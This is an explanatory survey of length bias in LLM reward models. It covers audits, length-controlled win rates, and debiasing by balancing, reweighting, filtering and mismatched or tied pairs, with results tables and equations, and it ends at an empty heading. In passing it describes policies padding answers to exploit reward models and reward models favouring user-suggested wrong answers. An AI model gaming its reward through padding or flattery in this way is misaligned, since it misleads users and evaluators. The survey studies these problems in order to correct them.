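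A reward model can also be biased against length. A model that always prefers the shorter response would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, and one that always prefers the plainer response would score 100% on the hard split of RM-Bench. A higher score after an attempt at debiasing may therefore mean that the model has learned to penalize length. Ruling this out would require testing it on matching pairs in which the longer or more elaborate response is better.

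### Length-controlled win rates

These tests all examine the reward model itself, but one can also examine the policy's outputs. The usual measure is the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model acts as judge and compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model. Since the judge may favour longer answers, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version in 2024, which estimates what the win rate would be if both sets of answers had the same length.

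As a simplified example, suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons (log-odds of 0.41) with answers that are 100 words longer than the reference answers. If 100 extra words raise the log-odds of winning by 0.3, as estimated from the judge's verdicts across the whole test, the adjusted log-odds are 0.41 − 0.3 = 0.11, which gives a length-controlled win rate of about 53%.

The adjustment makes it harder to climb a leaderboard by padding, but it also removes credit for useful extra words because it doesn't separate them from padding. *One Bias After Another* also points out that the adjustment is calculated from all the test examples together, so it may not fit individual prompts, where the effect of length can vary. Pooled correlations have a similar weakness.

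The length-controlled win rate can conflict with other measures, as it did for one model in the audit. For each reward model, the researchers removed an internal signal associated with length and compared the answers that the edited and original versions selected from 64 candidates. In a model from AllenAI, the edit brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011, but the edited version's selections won only 46.2% of length-controlled comparisons against the original's. For the other four models, the edit also brought the correlation closer to zero, and the win rate was above 50%.

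Reporting length and quality separately therefore also helps. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen3-4B, against the unmodified RM-Mistral reward model. Its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, and the rating for unnecessary verbosity, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 0.53 to 0.74. The quality rating went from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. A 21% increase in length with almost no gain in quality is fairly convincing evidence of padding. The answers of a second policy, Llama-3.2-3B, grew by only 6% and gained slightly more in quality, so the effect depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

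### The 2026 audit of open reward models

*One Bias After Another* examined three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, along with the AllenAI model and an older reward model based on DeBERTa. Its main test of length bias used school mathematics problems, where correctness can be held fixed. A language model wrote one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. It then wrote a more verbose version of the correct solution, averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the verbose version.

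The table shows these results next to the audit's correlations for the same models. The pooled figures are rank correlations on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, so they aren't strictly comparable with the within-prompt figures.

| Reward model | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt, chat | Within-prompt, maths | Correct solution preferred, concise | Correct solution preferred, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
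| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

DeBERTa has the classic length bias. It can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of ordinary length, but usually scores the correct one higher when it is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and their accuracy falls by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution is verbose. The audit interprets this as overcorrection, since the models' developers curated the training data to avoid rewarding verbosity. The problem is not limited to Skywork's models, as the AllenAI model has the largest drop.

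The three Skywork models' scores still rise slightly with length in chat and barely change with it among ordinary mathematics solutions, so the newer models do not penalize length in general. Their scores fall when someone makes an adequate solution nearly three times as long, which most readers would also find annoying. The main failure is that the models then sometimes score a wrong answer above a right one. The evidence on the cause is indirect, because the audit did not compare versions of the same model trained with and without the curated data.

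In the audit, the researchers took the average difference between a model's internal activations on verbose and concise correct solutions, removed that component and scored the solutions again. The AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and that of the larger Qwen-based Skywork model rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. Accuracy on concise solutions barely changed in either model. These results make it less likely that the models penalised the verbose rewrites only because they contained mistakes. In the Llama-based Skywork model, however, the edit recovered only 2 of the 7.5 points lost on verbose solutions. The removed component could also include other features of the rewrites, such as their style.

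Several other biases persist in current open reward models. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. On questions they could otherwise judge correctly, the models favoured a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when a user suggested it. The order of a question's answer options also affected the scores. Removing one internal component reduced the bias against uncertainty in every model, but did not cleanly fix the tendency to agree with the user.

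The audit also found that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more likely one language model was than others to produce each response, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This complicates length tests that use rewritten responses, because a rewrite can change the style along with the length. A within-prompt correlation between length and reward avoids the problem if all the responses come from the same policy.

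## Does filtering, balancing or reweighting existing pairs remove the bias?

Filtering, balancing or reweighting existing pairs can make a reward model much less sensitive to length, but it usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and a procedure that works on one dataset can fail on another. These methods are attractive because they need no new responses and few or no new labels. Their main limit is that the model can learn only distinctions that some of the existing pairs already contain.

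### Three early attempts

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested three changes to the reward models' training data on WebGPT, StackExchange and RLCD, using 7-billion-parameter language models. The experiments are still worth reading because the team then trained policies against the resulting reward models.

The most direct change was length balancing. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, in bins of 10 tokens. If the chosen response was 20 tokens longer more often than 20 tokens shorter, they randomly dropped pairs from the larger group until both groups were the same size. Given how often the longer response wins in each dataset, this must discard at least 11% of the pairs in WebGPT, 19% in StackExchange and 26% in RLCD.

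They also tried adding mismatched pairs, equal to 25% of the original data. Each one takes a prompt with its own rejected response and labels that response the winner over a chosen response to some other prompt. A poor answer to the right question thus beats a good answer to the wrong one. (Liu and colleagues later developed this kind of recombination more fully.)

The last change was to filter pairs by confidence, since a set of easy pairs might be teaching the model a shortcut. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for several epochs and measured its confidence on each pair as the average margin by which it scored the chosen response above the rejected one. They then trained a new model on about half of the pairs, and the version they report used the low-confidence ones.

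The table gives the within-prompt correlation between score and length, calculated from eight responses per prompt. The last column shows how often simulated judges preferred each policy to the one trained with the standard reward model. Before reinforcement learning, the policies' answers averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT, 203 on StackExchange and 59 on RLCD.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Accuracy | Correlation | Policy's mean length | Win rate against standard |
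|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | – | – |
| WebGPT | Mismatched pairs added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT | Low-confidence half | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| StackExchange | Standard | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| StackExchange | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| StackExchange | Mismatched pairs added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
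| StackExchange | Low-confidence half | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| RLCD | Standard | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Mismatched pairs added | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD | Low-confidence half | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Balancing worked on StackExchange. The reward's correlation with length nearly disappeared, and the policy's answers became shorter than they were before reinforcement learning, yet the judges preferred them. Accuracy fell by 8 points, but the longer response is preferred in 59.6% of that dataset's pairs. If the test pairs also favor longer responses, a model that stops using length will lose accuracy on them even if it judges quality as well as before. The balanced model still reached 61.9% accuracy with almost no correlation with length, so it must have learned something else.

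On WebGPT, the same procedure removed the correlation with length, but also most of the model's accuracy above chance. The balanced model scored 52.6%, lower than the 55.7% achieved by always picking the longer response. The standard model seems to have learned little from these pairs except length.

RLCD is the puzzling case, because the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 even though the training pairs had stopped favouring longer responses. The policy's answers were somewhat shorter than the standard policy's, but the judges liked them less.

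Adding mismatched pairs was the only change that reduced the correlation on every dataset without reducing accuracy. A likely reason is that the added pairs train the model to use a response's fit to its prompt, which is an easy alternative to length. In the researchers' training plots, the added pairs stand out for the model's high confidence on them. Length may also contribute, since rejected responses tend to be shorter and the added pairs therefore lean towards shorter winners, but it can't fully explain the result. If 100 original pairs split 60 to 40 in favour of the longer response, the longer response would have to win only two or three of 25 added pairs to even out the total, and responses to unrelated prompts are unlikely to be that lopsided.

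However, a lower correlation did not reliably make the policy's answers shorter. With the mismatched pairs, answers got shorter on WebGPT, stayed the same length on StackExchange and got longer on RLCD.

Filtering by confidence helped least. It reduced accuracy on all three datasets, and no resulting policy beat the standard one. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu and colleagues (2025) later found that balancing reduced both the correlation and overall accuracy, with the worst failures on prompts that call for a long answer.

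### Why balanced pairs can still teach length

Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses can still leave a strong length bias. Suppose the chosen response is 10 words longer in 90 pairs and 90 words shorter in the other 10. The averages are equal, but the longer response is chosen 90% of the time. Balancing within bins, as Singhal and colleagues did, prevents this.

Balancing length across the whole dataset does not rule out a length cue that works within topics. Take 100 pairs about travel plans, where the longer response wins 70 times, and 100 pairs about simple facts, where it wins 30 times. If the length differences are similar in both groups, length alone does not predict the winner in the combined data. But a reward model also receives the prompt, so it can learn to score the longer travel plan $\ln(70/30)\approx0.85$ points higher than the shorter one, and the longer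 factual answer lower by the same amount. Best-of-N would then pick the longest travel plan whenever other differences are small. Some of the pattern within each topic may be justified, but balancing the total does not remove the part that isn't.

In real datasets, longer responses are preferred on some topics and shorter ones on others. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because a brief refusal is often the harmless answer. Mixing such pairs with ordinary requests for help could make a dataset look balanced while each part still had a strong length bias.

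Balancing pairs by length also leaves in place other cues that correlate with length. In a hypothetical set of 100 balanced pairs, exactly one response in each pair has a bulleted list. The response with the list is longer in 65 pairs, of which it wins 40, and shorter in 35, of which it wins 25. The longer response wins half of all pairs, but the response with the list wins 65%. A logistic regression on both features gives the list a weight of 0.69 and greater length a weight of −0.22. A policy that lengthens its answer by adding a list still gains 0.47 points, so optimising against this model can make answers longer even though it penalises length itself.

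Moya and colleagues' analysis of DPO also suggests that balancing removes the average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses, but not the correlation between length and features that matter.

On RLCD, the reward model may have learned a cue other than length that is more common in longer responses. If a model's predicted probabilities match the labels on balanced pairs, they can't favour the longer response on average over those pairs. But Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation with length on new responses, which may differ from the training pairs. RLCD's losing answers were unhelpful on purpose, so a cue such as concrete suggestions would identify many winners. A policy's longer answers probably contain more suggestions than its shorter ones. This is a guess, but it would explain how balanced training pairs led to a correlation of 0.62.

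Singhal and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs has a disproportionate influence on the reward model because it can't learn much from the rest. They tracked each training pair over several epochs and found that the model's confidence stayed near zero for most of them. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer response, including when it was wrong. If their explanation is right, removing some pairs may leave the model just as dependent on the easiest of those that remain.

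A correlation of zero between score and length would not prove that the bias had gone. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that the usual correlation coefficient detects only linear relationships. A model that favoured medium-length answers over both short and long ones could have a correlation of zero and still be biased by length.

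### Weighting each pair by its effect on the bias

Balancing by length treats all pairs with the same length difference alike. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) instead estimate how each training pair affects the bias and weight it accordingly. They measure the bias with RM-Bench, which has a hard split where the better response is plainer, an easy split where it is more elaborate, and a normal split where both responses have the same style.

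They first trained a reward model in the usual way, from Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset. They then sampled slightly altered versions of it, using noise to move its parameters around while keeping them close to their trained values and favouring versions that still fit the training data. For each version, they recorded the loss on the training pairs and on each split of RM-Bench. The susceptibility of a split's loss $\phi$ to a training pair $z$ is

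$$\chi_z(\phi)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_z-L\big],$$

where $\ell_z$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair, $L$ is the average loss over the training set, and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. Suppose the versions that do unusually well on a certain pair also tend to do well on the hard split. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, which means that giving the pair more weight should reduce the loss on the hard split.

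The next step is to choose a target, written $d\mu$, for how the losses should change. The main target was $(2,-1,-2)$ for the easy, normal and hard splits. Asking a model to do worse on easy pairs sounds perverse, but those are the pairs on which a preference for elaborate answers earns it undeserved points. The weight of training pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger}d\mu)_j,$$

where $\chi$ is the table of all susceptibilities and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ picks the smallest change in weights that should move the losses in the desired direction. Finally, Wang and colleagues trained a new reward model with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight.

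For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference label by swapping the chosen and rejected responses, and used the absolute value of the weight.

They also tried a finer target with 15 losses, one for each combination of split and subject area. For comparison, they set weights by length difference alone. That comparison is a single run, and the other figures below are averages over five runs.

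| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three-loss target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |
| Length difference only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

With the three-loss target, the gap between the easy and hard splits shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy rose on the hard split by almost exactly as much as it fell on the easy one, and it fell slightly on pairs of matching style. The new model therefore relies much less on style but is no better at judging substance.

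The effect also varied greatly by subject. In chat, the new model scored 65.5% on the easy split and 65.9% on the hard one, closing the gap between them. In code, it scored 73.2% and 29.4%, practically the same as the original model.

The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the model should prefer a proper answer to a refusal. Accuracy on the easy split of this category fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a refusal less than half its length. The method had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and had reversed the labels of 27% of them. When they reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and trained again, accuracy recovered to 83.0% and the gain on the hard split remained.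 The longer response had won these pairs for a good reason, but the method could not separate them from the rest because its target mentioned only style.

The fifteen-loss target avoided this problem, with a drop of only 1.7 points in that category. But it reversed 18.1% of the labels and lost more on RewardBench 2.

The method does more than penalise length. The correlation between a pair's weight and the extra length of its chosen response was −0.23 for the three-loss target and close to zero for the finer one. Weights based only on length made the model prefer the plainer response too often, an overcorrection like the one *One Bias After Another* found in several curated reward models. This comparison is rather unfair to simple length weighting, though, because Wang and colleagues scaled it to match their own weights instead of tuning it. At that scale, many pairs with a moderately longer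 chosen response get negative weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a gentler version might do better.

The weights also show which kinds of data contribute to the bias. Pairs from OffsetBias, the collection designed to counter such biases, received more weight than average, while pairs from Magpie Ultra received less. In Magpie Ultra, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a base model wrote the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues found these pairs reasonable and generally beneficial, but they helped more on the easy split than on the hard one, as one would expect when the label depends only on which model wrote the response.

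There are good reasons to discount the headline gain of 14 points. RM-Bench supplied the losses that determined the weights, so the method was partly fitted to the benchmark used to test it. RewardBench 2 is more independent, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the target. The changes in weight are also too large for the linear approximation behind the formula to guarantee the result, so the evidence that the method works is only empirical.

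Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma also help some other models. They raised accuracy on the hard split by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. The weights therefore seem to reflect both the data and something particular to the Gemma family. Reusing them avoids having to estimate the susceptibilities again, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

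### How selecting good pairs can let length back in

Developers often filter preference data for reasons unrelated to length. If they filter with a reward model, its biases can determine which pairs they keep.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, wanted to discard pairs with conflicting labels. They built datasets in which one aspect of quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, decided each label. For every aspect they trained a small proxy reward model, which then scored the pairs labelled on other aspects. The preference divergence of a pair $z$ labelled on aspect $k$ is

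$$\mathrm{PD}(z)=-\sum_{k'\neq k}\Delta\tilde r_{k'}(z),$$

where $\Delta\tilde r_{k'}(z)$ is the lead that the proxy for aspect $k'$ gives the chosen response, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A very negative value means that the other aspects agree with the label. Zhang and colleagues kept the most negative pairs, 30% of the total in their main experiment on UltraFeedback, and trained a policy on them with DPO.

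If all the proxies favour longer responses, they will agree most strongly on pairs whose chosen response is much longer. A filter meant to find reliable labels will then select the pairs with the strongest length cue. When Zhang and colleagues left out their length correction, the selected pairs were heavily skewed towards much longer chosen responses.

The correction has two parts. The first draws a more balanced sample for training the proxies. If the chosen response is longer in a share $f^+$ of the pairs and shorter in a share $f^-$, the sample includes the two groups in proportion to $e^{f^+/\tau}$ and $e^{f^-/\tau}$. With $\tau=1$, a split of 60 to 40 becomes 55 to 45, so this reduces the imbalance without removing it.

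The other part subtracts a length term from the score difference in the training loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\rho\,\Delta\mathrm{len}\big).$$

Here $\Delta\mathrm{len}$ is the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's, and $\rho$ is a small constant (unrelated to the pair weights above). Zhang and colleagues subtract the same term again when they use the proxy to score pairs. In principle this should change nothing, because a flexible enough model can add $\rho$ times the length to its own score, which cancels the subtraction and leaves the original length bias. The penalty can only work because training is brief, so the model may not fully unlearn the small preference for shorter responses it starts with.

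The penalty seemed to help in practice. With a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 11.7% without the penalty to 13.8% with the chosen value of $\rho$. Training on all the data gave 9.3%. On a second dataset, with a Llama policy, the win rate rose less, from 6.9% to 7.6%.

Removing both parts of the correction gave a less clear result. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the full data, and computed a score in which 1 means parity.

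| Share of pairs kept | With length correction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 30% | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| 40% | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.27 |

The corrected selection was ahead with 30% of the pairs but behind with 40% or 50%. These differences are about as large as the variation between test sets, so no single one is strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a judge that favours longer answers, and report that the corrected version consistently led on the length-controlled win rate. Their explanation is plausible, since the uncorrected selection tends to pick pairs that train a policy to write more. The case for the correction therefore depends largely on which measure one trusts.

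Long pairs may be worth selecting for other reasons. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects 10% of the Skywork pairs by the gap between the two responses' implicit DPO rewards. As a check, it also tests the longest 10% of pairs. The reward model trained on the longest pairs scored higher on RewardBench than one trained on a random 10%, but clearly lower than one trained on the pairs selected by reward gap. Adjusting the reward gap for length did not improve the selection. RewardBench measures accuracy, so these results don't show that the selected data are free of length bias.

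### Training on the opening of each response

Another approach keeps every pair and label but shortens the responses. To find where in a response the evidence of quality lies, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, trained reward models on only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of each response's tokens. They also describe the cuts as a way of removing noise. The table gives the models' overall accuracy on RewardBench.

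| Dataset | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

Half of each response worked as well or nearly as well as the full text on two datasets and better on the third. Policies trained with DPO on the Skywork pairs showed a similar pattern. Their length-controlled win rate was 24.9% with full responses and 25.2% with half. With a quarter, it fell to 21.1%, slightly below the model's 21.5% before training.

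Cutting the responses preserves the length cue because the cuts are proportional. Responses of 300 and 200 tokens, for example, become 150 and 100 when halved, and the longer one is still longer. A reward model that only compared lengths would learn the same preference from the shortened pairs as from the originals, so stable accuracy after cutting is compatible with a strong length bias. The decline in accuracy at 25% suggests that the models also use the content, since the relative lengths are the same at every cut.

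The overall figures also obscure large changes in accuracy on particular tasks. When the model was trained on only the first 40% of each Skywork response, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%. Qi and colleagues warn that training on openings may improve benchmark results while moving models further from what people value. A reward model trained this way is not trained on the ends of responses, so it has little chance to learn that the second half is padding.

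Cutting both responses to the same fixed number of tokens would remove the difference in length from most pairs. But the opening can still reveal how long the full response was, for instance by introducing a list of ten points.

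## What do mismatched prompts and tie labels teach a reward model?

Pairing a prompt with responses to other prompts teaches a reward model to give lower scores to responses that don't fit the prompt. It also makes cues such as length less predictive, because the same text wins under its own prompt but loses under others. Tie labels train the model to score two responses equally, which should make it less likely to reward whatever differs between them. In the main experiment that combined the two methods, the ties added little. They helped much more in small controlled tests, where the researchers could ensure that the tied responses were about equally good.

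### Fifteen comparisons from three prompts

Mismatched pairs were the most promising change that Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023. Liu and colleagues developed the idea into a method called the robust reward model (RRM). The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. How much better one response serves the prompt ($S$) depends on the prompt and both responses, while artifacts such as length or stock phrases ($A$) depend on the responses alone. $S$ influences the preference label, but ordinary preference pairs aren't always enough to determine whether $A$ does too.

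If artifacts don't influence the label, changing the prompt can reverse the label even though both responses, and so their artifacts, stay the same. Replacing one irrelevant losing response with another should not change the label, even though the artifacts change. Liu and colleagues build both kinds of pairs with two rules: a response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie.

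Here is a made-up dataset of three pairs, in which the longer response always wins.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra, where Parliament has sat since 1927." (7 words) | "Sydney." (1 word) |
| How do I boil an egg? | A careful method (120 words) | A vague tip (15 words) |
| Write a birthday greeting for a colleague. | A warm message (50 words) | A flat message (12 words) |

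Under the first prompt, the six responses form 15 pairs. One is the original pair, in which "Canberra" is preferred to "Sydney". In eight more, one of these two answers is preferred to one of the four borrowed responses, so "Sydney" is preferred to the careful egg method even though it is wrong. Liu and colleagues accept this because a rejected response is usually still an acceptable attempt at the prompt. The other six pairs are ties between borrowed responses, such as the careful egg method and the vague tip, since neither names a capital.

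The other two prompts give 15 pairs each in the same way. Across all three prompts, 24 pairs compare a response written for the prompt with a borrowed one. The longer response wins exactly 12 of them, because every pair of texts compared this way appears under two prompts with opposite winners. For example, the egg method beats the Canberra answer under the egg prompt and loses to it under the capital prompt. Responses with a given length, or any other property of the text alone, therefore win as often as they lose.

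For the real dataset, Liu and colleagues shuffled the examples twice to match each prompt with two other examples. They kept only the combinations that use the original prompt, which adds eight pairs with a winner and six ties to each original pair.

They argue that training on these labels removes the causal arrow from artifact to preference. Artifacts don't affect preference in the constructed labels, but a network can fit those labels and still be biased. For example, a scoring rule could give every off-topic response 0 points and every on-topic response 5 points plus a bonus for length. This rule would agree with all the constructed labels and still favour the longer of two on-topic responses. Only experiments can show whether real reward models learn a similar rule.

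### Keeping the pairs that the first model gets wrong

Adding 14 new pairs for each of the 700,000 originals produces 9.8 million pairs, most of them probably too easy to teach a reward model much. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary pairwise reward model from Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, and used it to score a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair if the predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. A pair with an on-topic winner stays if this first model gives the winner at most an 80% chance, and a tie, for which the correct probability is 50%, stays if the model gives either response at least 70%.

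The original pairs and the constructed pairs that passed the filter made 2.4 million training examples in total. About 1.7 million of these must have been constructed pairs, roughly a third of those checked. Liu and colleagues don't report how many were ties.

The filter saves computation, but it probably also strengthens the correction for length. A model that favours long responses will make most of its mistakes on pairs where the on-topic response is the shorter one. The filter keeps these pairs, and their short winners offset the long winners in the original data. The published length distributions fit this explanation, since chosen responses are longer on average than rejected ones in the original data but shorter in the final data. RRM therefore works partly by balancing length, without anyone having to identify length as the problem.

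### What the robust reward model gained and lost

Liu and colleagues trained the new model the same way as the first and compared the two on RewardBench. They repeated the comparison with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

| Test | 9B, ordinary | 9B, RRM | 2B, ordinary | 2B, RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% | 96.49% | 97.21% |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% | 42.54% | 49.01% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% | 72.70% | 72.71% |
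| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% | 72.30% | 70.08% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% | 71.01% | 72.25% |

Chat Hard accounts for most of the gain. Many of its pairs come from LLMBar, a test set in which the losing response often answers a related but different instruction. The mismatched pairs train the model to make a similar distinction, so the 14-point gain may come more from better judgment of whether a response fits the prompt than from reduced length bias.

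The loss on reasoning is not trivial, because the larger model's error rate rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why the model did not improve on reasoning, but not why it got worse.

They also used the 9-billion-parameter reward models to select answers from Gemma-2-9b-it or to train it, and compared the resulting answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval. MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, is scored out of 10. ODIN is a reward model by Chen and colleagues with separate outputs for quality and length.

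| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 | – |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 | – |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 | – |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 | – |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
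| RRM | DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

With DPO, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only about 2. The policy won about as often as before with answers 29% shorter, which is an improvement if the extra text was padding. With best-of-64, the raw win rate rose by about 5 points. ODIN produced even shorter answers, but its raw win rate was lower than the ordinary model's.

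The smaller reward models gave similar results. With best-of-64, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate from 47.32% to 60.42% and cut the mean length from 2,316 to 1,870 characters.

Researchers already knew about length as a cue, so Liu and colleagues also planted an artificial one. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses and trained both kinds of reward model on the altered data. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them, and measured how often the answer each reward model selected contained it.

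A reward model unaffected by the phrase would select answers containing it as often as they occur. If 5% of answers contain the phrase, a model that always selected such an answer when one was available would do so 34% of the time from 8 answers and 96% of the time from 64. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model. A second experiment, with bold text and an emoji, gave a similar result for the emoji. These results are the best evidence that the method works on cues nobody has identified in advance, though only for cues that don't depend on the prompt.

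### What the ties added

Removing the ties from RRM's training data barely changed the policy. The length-controlled win rate fell by 0.76 points, or about six of AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons, and the mean length changed by one character. On MT-Bench, the version without ties scored slightly lower on the first turn (8.65 against 8.70) but higher on the second (8.21 against 7.87) and higher overall. Liu and colleagues say the ties slightly improved results on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench's first turn, but it would be equally fair to say the ties made no detectable difference.

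The ablation also covers only one DPO run, with no RewardBench scores and no planted-phrase test for the version without ties. Liu and colleagues did not train a version with ties but no mismatched winners, so it is unclear whether the ties would have worked well on their own.

One possible explanation is that both kinds of constructed pair reduce length bias in the same way. In mismatched pairs with a winner, length doesn't predict which response wins, so rewarding length tends to raise the loss. Rewarding length tends to raise the loss on ties too. Once the pairs with a winner have removed most of the reward for length, adding ties would have little further effect.

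### Why ties shrink the weight on length

A tie label sets the target probability at 0.5. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores (or, in a pairwise model, the log-odds that the first response wins), the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{tie}}(d)=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\big],$$

which is smallest when $d=0$. Liu and colleagues use this label directly. Moya and colleagues, who call their method tie training, instead pick the winner of each tied pair at random and leave the usual loss unchanged. On average the two come to the same thing.

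When two responses are equally good, training on random preference labels shrinks the gap between their scores. Suppose the model scores the longer response 2 points higher. Compared with equal scores, this lowers the loss by 0.57 if the random label favors the longer response, but raises it by 1.43 if the label favors the shorter one. Because both labels are equally likely, the gap raises the average loss, so training reduces it.

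Moya and colleagues calculate how much it shrinks in their simplified setting of fixed features and small changes to the weights. They mainly analyse DPO, but show that the same results apply to a Bradley-Terry reward model. Take the simplest case, with one feature for quality and one for length. Let $\bar c$ and $\bar s$ be the chosen response's average lead in quality and in length, with both scaled so that the average squared difference within a pair is 1. Let $\rho$ be the average product of the two leads. For a reward model, their equation then gives length a weight of

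$$w=\frac{2(\bar s-\rho\,\bar c)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Now make a share $t$ of the training pairs ties between responses of equal quality, and let $v$ be their average squared difference in length. The weight becomes

$$w_{\mathrm{ties}}=\frac{2(\bar s-\rho\,\bar c)}{1-\rho^2+k},\qquad k=\frac{t\,v}{1-t}.$$

The ties don't affect the numerator, because their labels favour the longer response half the time, but they do increase the denominator. If $\rho=0$ and 30% of the pairs are ties, the weight falls to 70% of its former size when $v=1$, and to 32% when $v=5$. Ties between responses of very different lengths are therefore more useful.

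In this simple model, the weight approaches zero but never changes sign, which is attractive given the overcorrected reward models in *One Bias After Another*. With several spurious features, the proof also assumes, roughly, that the ties don't amplify the correlations behind those features' weights. The dataset still needs some ordinary pairs, because a reward model can't learn from ties alone that higher quality is better.

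### Tests with known answers

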